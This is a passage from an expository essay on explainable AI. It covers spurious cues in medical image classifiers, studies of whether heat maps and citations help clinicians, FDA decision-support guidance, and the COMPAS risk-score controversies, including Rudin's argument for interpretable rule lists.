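A heat map revealed the markers because a marker occupies one place in the picture. Heat maps are less useful for a cue that is spread across the image or overlaps with a real sign of disease. For example, if a skin-cancer model responds to the colour of the light, a heat map may still highlight the mole, because the light changes the mole's colour too. A doctor looking at that map would have no reason to suspect a false cue.

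*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes what seems to be a similar case. Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. Their heat maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but they also found a bias from the database. This fits what Zech and colleagues found, since a network that can recognise a hospital from most parts of an X-ray can probably do so from the lungs. However, Bassi and Attux had not planted a cue, so it is unclear exactly what their maps missed.

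*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that confirmation bias can also lead researchers who use heat maps to overestimate a model. Someone who expects a model to use the lung area of an image may accept a patch of colour there as proof that it has found the disease.

### Auditing skin classifiers with generated images

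In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the models came from smartphone apps that people could already use on themselves. The audit used counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for a model to give a different answer.

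For each model, the researchers trained networks to produce two altered versions of a skin photograph, one that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. They adjusted the training so that the networks would change only features that affected the model's output. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma and noted every difference they could see. Their notes on thousands of images showed which features moved each model's output toward benign or malignant.

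All five models relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, especially darker pigment in the lesion. But *More than skin deep* (Allen School, 2024), which describes the published audit, reports that at least one model also responded to hair or to the pinkness of the surrounding skin. Darker images and cooler colours affected one model's output, and both can depend on the lighting or the camera. The audit also helped separate reasonable errors from unreasonable ones. Calling a harmless but very dark mole malignant was reasonable, since a dermatologist would probably have biopsied it too, but an error caused by pink skin around the mole was unreasonable.

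A count of these differences is only a rough measure of how much a feature matters. As DeGrave and colleagues point out, the count also depends on what the image generator tends to change and on what dermatologists can see. A subtle change in texture could have a large effect on the model without ever appearing in the dermatologists' notes.

Other groups have built similar tools for tissue slides and retinal photographs. The retinal paper, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, reports that experts found its altered images realistic. Realism is useful but doesn't make an image a faithful explanation. A generator that has learned what diseased eyes look like could draw a convincing lesion even if the classifier mostly responds to something else.

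Models that combine images with text need a different kind of check, because they may get the answer from the text. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of GPT-4V, an early model of this kind that newer ones have long since replaced. Its first diagnosis was correct for 8.3% of 206 clinical images without context, and for 29.1% when it also received clinical information. Radiologists use a patient's history too, so the improvement isn't a fault in itself. To measure how much the model relied on the text, researchers could pair each image with another patient's history and check whether the diagnosis matches the image or the history.

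### Inspection and testing at a new hospital

Testing a model at a new hospital can show that it fails there, but the score alone doesn't show why. Zech and colleagues list several differences that could have affected their results in Indiana. All the X-rays there came from outpatients, while many of Mount Sinai's came from patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A hospital that saw only the lower score wouldn't know whether to correct the labels, retrain the model or stop using it. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues checked whether different labels or an overly complex network could explain the drop, and found that neither could.

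Some false cues also work at the new hospital, so a model's score stays high there. Zech and colleagues mention models that detect pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the condition itself. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with pneumothorax in a test set already have a tube, and the model finds 76 of those but only 6 of the other 20. Overall it finds 82%, and it may do just as well at any hospital that treats patients the same way. But in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube, it would find 30%.

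Once someone suspects the tubes, though, they can check for the problem without looking inside the model, by scoring it separately on patients with and without tubes. Much of Zech and colleagues' evidence came from tests like this, such as ranking X-rays by hospital or changing the pneumonia rates. Inspecting the model is most useful for finding out which test to run. The asthma rule and the left-right markers were easy to check once people noticed them, but a standard test would not have revealed either.

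None of these audits measured whether finding a false cue led to better care, or whether doctors decide better when they see such explanations. All five models in the skin audit had already done poorly on the one set of photographs known to be absent from their training data, so there were signs of trouble before the audit. The audit added a list of things a developer could try to fix. If a model responds to the colour of the light, for example, the developer can photograph the same moles under different lamps, correct the colours before the images reach the model, and check whether the predictions still change.

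## Medicine: whether explanations help clinicians decide

A doctor has to judge a model's prediction about a single patient, without the months that researchers can spend auditing the model. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe. His doctor has his history, blood tests and chest X-ray, and a model rates pneumonia as likely. She may also see a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to this rating. If the model is wrong and she follows it, she may give him antibiotics while his actual problem, heart failure, gets worse.

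A clinician probably won't study a heat map for long. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, timed ten clinicians as they estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians took about 17 seconds per image when they saw a model's estimate and about 20 seconds when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

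### What a useful explanation would do

Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on a model when it is less accurate than the clinician, and under-reliance as ignoring it when it is more accurate. They call reliance appropriate when the clinician does neither. A useful explanation should therefore make a doctor more likely to accept correct predictions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

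An explanation can appear useful even if it only makes a doctor accept more of a model's predictions, right or wrong. Suppose the doctor and the model each judge whether 100 patients have pneumonia, and they disagree about 25. The table shows how many more correct diagnoses the doctor makes with the model than without it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Explanation | Correct predictions she accepts | Wrong predictions she accepts | Net gain if the model is right in 15 of the 25 | Net gain if it is right in 10 |
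|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Persuasive | 80% | 80% | +4 | −4 |
| Useful | 70% | 30% | +7.5 | +2.5 |

A persuasive explanation helps if the model is usually right when it and clinicians disagree, but does harm at a hospital where the model is usually wrong in those cases. To distinguish persuasive explanations from useful ones, researchers have to include wrong predictions in their experiments, and some don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the experiment included only cases where the advice was correct.

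### Heat maps from biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. In an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused the respiratory failure.

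The first two of the nine vignettes came without model predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the researchers trained a network to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another model was biased towards predicting heart failure in overweight people, and its heat map highlighted body fat, according to Axios'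 *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the standard and biased models, while heat maps changed it by only about two. For the biased models, the interval for the effect of the heat maps runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the heat maps might have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting false alarms, which lowered specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it.

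Unfaithful explanations didn't cause this, because the heat maps correctly showed that the models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice such an obvious flaw and stop relying on the predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, which may partly explain why they didn't. Someone who doesn't expect a model to be biased might think a heat map that highlights a rib is just badly drawn.

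The clinicians also had less evidence than DeGrave's team, which could test its suspicion by swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Each clinician saw three biased predictions and couldn't test anything. However, the survey was online and involved no real patients, and the clinicians were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the heat maps better.

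### A readable model that people failed to correct

A heat map is a vague explanation, so people might do better with a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price, with one exception. Some participants could see the weights in the model, a linear regression, while others saw it as a black box. The researchers also varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight.

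The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who could see the weights could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights corrected this price less than those who saw the model as a black box.

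The participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than any other group. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, even for ordinary apartments, where copying the model would have made them more accurate. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results.

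Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked how odd the apartment was because the weights gave them too much to take in. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

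Hospitals could copy both ideas by asking doctors to record their own diagnoses first and by warning them when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The warning would also work with a black-box model, since it only requires comparing patients' records. Doctors may be more careful than members of the public paid a flat fee of $2.50 or less, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study also missed errors that the researchers had meant to be obvious.

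### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies don't show a consistent benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some studies that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

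In three studies, explanations did more harm than good when the model was wrong, because they convinced clinicians to accept its advice. More encouragingly, explanations of incorrect advice in two other studies reduced clinicians' trust in the model or their sense that they understood it. Explanations of individual predictions seemed more useful than general information about the model.

The average result of the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues obscures large differences. Nine sonographers and a doctor in training estimated fetal age from 65 images, first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations too. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might compare a fetus with a 30-week one she has seen before.

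| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Appropriate reliance rose only from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be due to chance.

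The model alone was the most accurate, so these clinicians would have done best on average by copying it. But they didn't normally estimate fetal age by eye, so the result may not apply to tasks they know well. The explanations also didn't increase trust. Hatherley and colleagues had replied to London that doctors may ignore an accurate model they don't understand. The trust result weakens that reply, because it suggests that explaining a model doesn't necessarily make doctors use it more.

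Language models can give a different kind of explanation by citing sources that a doctor can read. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how physicians changed their answers after seeing a model's answer and its citations. They were much more likely to accept the model's answer if they judged that at least one source supported it.

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
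|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: accepted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

Supporting sources were associated with a 43-point gain in the first situation and a 57-point loss in the second. At these rates, they would improve accuracy overall only if the first situation were at least a third more common than the second. The sources may not have caused all of the difference, since a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to judge that a source supported it. But this is the pattern one would expect from a persuasive explanation.

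The evidence that AI advice itself helps is stronger. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* also covers meta-analyses from 2026, which pool many studies and find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one, though the size of the benefit varies and the studies have a substantial risk of bias. These comparisons do not measure whether explanations add to the benefit of the advice.

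Some experiments find that explanations improve decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that, when lay people and a model had both misjudged a radiology report, explanations of the model's mistake could lead people to the right answer. But nobody can yet reliably predict when explanations will help.

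### Whether to explain individual predictions at all

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what about that part mattered. The doctor has to guess the reason, and will tend to assume that the model used the same evidence she would have.

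A method that works well on average can still give an unfaithful explanation for one patient, and a doctor has no practical way to tell when it has. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods produce explanations that don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test models thoroughly, both on their own data and at other hospitals, than require an explanation for every output.

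In a related argument in *Science* the same year, Babic and colleagues wrote that post-hoc explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Cynthia Rudin would prefer a readable model, which avoids this problem, but the apartment experiments suggest that people can still miss an error when they can see the true calculation.

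Heat maps may be a poor kind of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that showed similar examples or used medical concepts. Heat maps and other feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinion of the model, and their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile", and the example-based explanations in the ultrasound experiment had no clear benefit.

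Others would train clinicians to recognise a model's limits. There is little evidence that this helps, though it seems sensible when so many clinicians don't know that models can be biased. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. Knowing more about AI had no effect on clinicians' performance in one study and made it worse in another.

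The best-supported reply is that developers should use explanations before a model reaches patients. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says engineers need to know how a model works to debug it, but careful testing can be enough for the clinicians who use it. He describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. A doctor who saw this might dismiss the model, because the priest didn't make the patient ill. Yet if nine of its last ten predictions of death within 24 hours were right, she should call the family. Here the explanation would make her rely on the model too little, but it would help a researcher studying why patients die by showing that the model doesn't identify the causes.

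Giving explanations to developers also fits the evidence on false cues, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. Developers have time to study thousands of predictions and test for flaws they suspect. They can also remove a flaw for every future patient, while a doctor who notices it can protect only her own patients.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software can depend on whether a doctor can check the software's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

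Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", as the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the condition, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she decides about an individual patient.

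The X-ray models in Jabbour's experiment would fail the first condition, so adding a heat map could not exempt them from the device rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FDA would not enforce those rules against software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary, including a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, if the radiologist checks the draft. Software that derives the findings from the image itself is still a device.

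To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. A company could provide most of this for a black-box model. A doctor could learn from it when to use the model, but not why the model recommended a particular drug for her patient. European rights to an explanation have a different purpose, because they belong to the person a decision affects.

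The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. A version dated January 29 replaced it, according to a transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

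Under the revised guidance, the FDA won't enforce the device rules against software just because it gives one clinically appropriate recommendation instead of a list of options. This may make clinicians more likely to rely too much on the software. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians agreed with an AI system more often when it told them what to do than when it gave them neutral information.

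The FDA also now considers urgency under the fourth condition instead of the third. It says that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition because the professional may be unable to review the software's reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* gives some support to the concern about urgency, linking over-reliance to time pressure and to very reassuring explanations.

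The guidance leaves it unclear how an opaque model could pass the test. The "basis" for a recommendation might mean the model's calculation, which nobody can review in a large language model, or it might mean the medical evidence. In the second case, a doctor could read a cited guideline and check that it applies to her patient without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. That would be a real check if she did it carefully, but the physicians in the citation study gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

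An opaque model that fails the test can still reach patients as a regulated device if its maker meets the FDA's requirements for devices. A model that passes avoids those requirements, partly because a professional is supposed to check its recommendations. The law's wording covers what the software is intended to let the professional do, and doesn't require the company to show that doctors actually catch the model's errors. A company could measure this with an experiment like Jabbour's, by giving doctors some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

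## Law: risk scores and the right to reasons

A patient can benefit from an accurate model that nobody understands, but a judge who sends someone to prison also owes him a reason he can dispute. He may want to show that the court has a fact wrong, or that the facts don't justify the sentence. A risk score's average accuracy doesn't help him do either. If a score is right about 90 of every 100 people, the other ten need a way to show that it is wrong about them.

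The FDA's test of independent review is whether a doctor can check a recommendation. In law, the person harmed by a decision usually has the strongest motive to find a mistake in it, but may have no technical training. That person needs to know which facts counted against them and how much difference each one made.

### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the company Northpointe developed it from a questionnaire with 137 entries. Some entries record age and past crimes, while others concern the person's circumstances, such as how hard they find it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues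 doubt that courts should use such answers, which come close to measuring poverty.

Northpointe's documentation gives the calculation in outline. The program combines answers into subscales, multiplies each subscale by a weight and adds the results. For violent crime, the formula is roughly

raw score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

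The program then converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population. Northpointe keeps secret the weights and how the answers produce each subscale. This secrecy, rather than any complexity, makes COMPAS a black box. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* says it would apparently be an interpretable model if the company published it.

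Secrecy can mislead the judge as well as the defendant. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that a low score already accounts for a brutal assault could release someone dangerous.

### How often the form contains a mistake

Court staff enter much of the data by hand. Suppose they get each entry wrong 1% of the time, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. For a form with 130 entries,

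chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin uses the same 1% error rate to argue that more than half of all forms contain a mistake. That rate is an assumption, and 73% overstates the share of scores that are wrong. Rudin and colleagues count only 26 entries in the subscales behind the general score, and 26 in those behind the violence score. With the two ages added, each score depends on 28 entries, and there is a 25% chance that at least one is wrong. Some of those mistakes would be too small to change the score. A rule that used only age, sex and past offences would have about a 3% chance of a mistake in its inputs.

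Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which courts relied on COMPAS scores based on an incorrect criminal history, and the person had no way to get the score corrected after the decision. In data from Broward County, Florida, they also found many people with long criminal records and low scores. They couldn't tell whether someone had mistyped these records or whether COMPAS gives little weight to past crimes.

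Publishing a formula doesn't prevent typing errors, which have occurred even in transparent systems. Rudin and colleagues mention that an error in another scoring system led a court to release a man who then committed a murder while on bail. But if the formula is public, a defence lawyer or a prosecutor can recalculate the score.

### ProPublica's analysis and its critics

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with arrests over the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. It used a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean about the same risk for both groups.

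Both sides could be right about the numbers. The table shows two invented groups with different rearrest rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Scored as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Scored as high risk and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Share of high-risk people who were rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not rearrested who had scored as high risk | 40% | 10% |

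A high score means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, and 60% of the people later rearrested in each group had been labelled high risk. But among people who aren't rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to have been labelled high risk. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect score can have the same meaning and the same rates of both kinds of error in each group. A court couldn't learn from the formula which kind of fairness to prefer, or whether the data are unfair because the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour.

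ProPublica also claimed that race raised a person's score even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. It based this claim on a regression that imitated COMPAS. Such a regression is a post-hoc explanation and has the same weakness as the analyst's imitation of the hospital's secret rule. Rudin and colleagues argue that the regression handled age wrongly and that the resulting error appeared as an effect of race.

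To find out how COMPAS treats age, researchers looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no criminal history, so their subscales should have contributed almost nothing, leaving only the effect of age. According to the documentation, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowered the general raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

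Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's regression assumes a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published code instead sorts people into three age bands, which can cause a similar problem. An 18-year-old and a 24-year-old fall into the same band, although their raw scores would differ by about 0.34 on Rudin and colleagues' curve. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the others, the regression would count part of the effect of age as an effect of race.

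After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race beyond race's connection with age and criminal history. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify this. They had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, so their account is also a post-hoc explanation based on assumptions. If Northpointe had published the formula, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

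ProPublica's finding about unequal errors doesn't depend on the regression. Comparing the scores with the arrests was enough to reveal the disparity, but the dispute over its cause persisted because nobody could inspect the model. Even proof that COMPAS ignores race wouldn't have removed the disparity. Rudin and colleagues built a model that used only age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

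### Two challenges to secret scores

Eric Loomis challenged COMPAS in the Wisconsin courts. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret formula at sentencing violated his right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate.

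In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could see the scores and check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. But it said judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required that judges receive a written warning that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

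Checking the inputs is useful but isn't enough. If Loomis had found that his form listed one arrest too many, he couldn't have shown without the weights whether correcting it would lower his score from 8 to 7 or from 8 to 4. The judge has a similar problem, since she can't tell from the warning how far to adjust a score that may be too high. The clinicians who followed biased X-ray models mostly failed to correct for the flaw even though they could see heat maps of it.

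Teachers in Houston got further. Their school district used a secret statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The district did not check the calculations itself. It also would not correct an individual teacher's score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district. Rerunning it could also have changed everyone else's score.

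A federal judge ruled in May 2017 that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their other main claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets. If the teachers won, the remedy would be for the district to stop using secret scores to make employment decisions. The two sides settled later that year, so no court made a final ruling on the claim. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers couldn't verify.

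Teachers at risk of losing their jobs did better in court than a man facing prison, which seems odd. One difference is that the Houston scores could be the grounds for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. The Wisconsin court's reasoning relies heavily on the sentencing judge making up her own mind, which may be hard once she has seen the score.

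### Rudin's argument for simple models

Cynthia Rudin wants to avoid such cases by replacing black boxes. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* can be stated in three steps:

1. Post-hoc explanations of a black box are not faithful to what it computes.
2. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and past offences, simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones.
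3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use the simple models.

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which applies to him. Even an explanation that always matched the model's results could misstate its reasons if it used different facts. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation that imitates a score could attribute a man's high risk rating to his being Black, although the score never uses race.

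Rudin is right that many popular explanation methods are unfaithful, and her argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model. It is less convincing against small, local explanations, which can be accurate without being complete. If a court changes one entry on a defendant's form, reruns the real program and sees the score fall from 8 to 4, it has learned something true about the program without replacing it with an imitation. Sokol and Vogt's example of a search through a large decision tree showed the same thing.

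### A rule list that matches COMPAS

For the claim about accuracy, Rudin's best-known evidence comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that learns short lists of rules. From the Broward County data it produced this model:

| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Is the person a man aged 18 to 20? | Arrest within two years |
| If not, is the person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences? | Arrest within two years |
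| If not, does the person have more than three prior offences? | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

A person could have written these rules, but an algorithm chose them. It looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much each extra rule must improve accuracy. In the comparison with COMPAS it was 0.005, so the algorithm added a rule only if it reduced the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical proofs to discard large groups of lists that can't contain the best one. It finished the search on the Broward County data in under a minute.

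*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared CORELS with COMPAS on ten test sets, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. On average, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied between test sets by about 1.8 or 1.9 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show that either method is more accurate.

A defendant can use the rule list without an expert. The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. If one of those offences belongs to another man with the same name, correcting the record leaves him with one, and the prediction changes to no arrest. His lawyer could show this to the judge in a minute.

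The tie between CORELS and COMPAS shows that the secrecy of COMPAS brought no gain in accuracy on these data. It is weaker evidence that simple models match complex ones in general, because CORELS learned its rules from people in the same county where the researchers tested it, while Northpointe's experts designed COMPAS for wider use. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no also discards information a judge might use. Neither method is very accurate. About 45% of the people in the data were rearrested, so predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time.

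Rudin also cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. The pneumonia models of Caruana and colleagues partly support her, since a flexible, interpretable model performed about as well as black boxes, while logistic regression did worse. So when one simple model does worse than a black box, a different one may still match it.

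The dispute is hard to settle because a small loss of accuracy can matter. A 1% difference in accuracy across 10,000 defendants means 100 more wrong predictions, some about people who will go on to hurt someone. Alex John London's objection to simple models in medicine also applies here. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a full black box, but most of the applications she lists use structured data, where her claim is most likely to hold.

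Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would allow a black box that is clearly better, which partly answers London's objection.

Companies would have less reason to develop scores if they had to publish them. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics are willing to build such models for free in criminal justice, and Rudin suggests that public bodies could pay for others with a lump sum. She also thinks companies now have too little reason to be careful, because a wrong score can keep someone in prison for extra years while the company that sold it loses nothing.

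Companies also argue that people could cheat a score if its formula were published. Rudin answers that people should only be able to improve a well-designed score by improving what it measures. Many scores aren't that well designed. Borrowers, for example, can improve their credit scores just by raising their credit limits. The CORELS rules would be hard to cheat because they use a defendant's age and past offences, which he can't change. But a defendant who knew the COMPAS weights could lie about how hard he finds it to get work.

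### Letters, recordings and photographs

A rule list needs facts such as "two prior offences", but much of the evidence in legal cases comes as letters, recordings or photographs, and a single word or pixel is seldom a reason for a decision. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has made image models much more accurate and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She maintains that designers can still build some forms of it into an image model without losing accuracy.

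One option she mentions is case-based reasoning, in which a model bases its answer on similar cases, as lawyers do when they argue from precedent. But if a neural network selects the similar cases, someone still has to work out on what basis it matched them.

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is at least as strong for images. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. These explanations are poor, but there may be no simple model that is equally accurate. If there isn't, a court has to accept a less accurate model, accept a decision that nobody can properly explain, or leave the decision to a person, and Rudin's argument doesn't settle which it should choose.

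A court could sometimes use a black-box model to extract facts from documents and a published rule to decide what follows from them. For example, the model could report that a tenant missed two rent payments, and the tenant could check this against his bank statements without knowing how the model read his file. This fails for questions like whether a witness is telling the truth, which can't be reduced to checkable facts.

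### Readable but unfair

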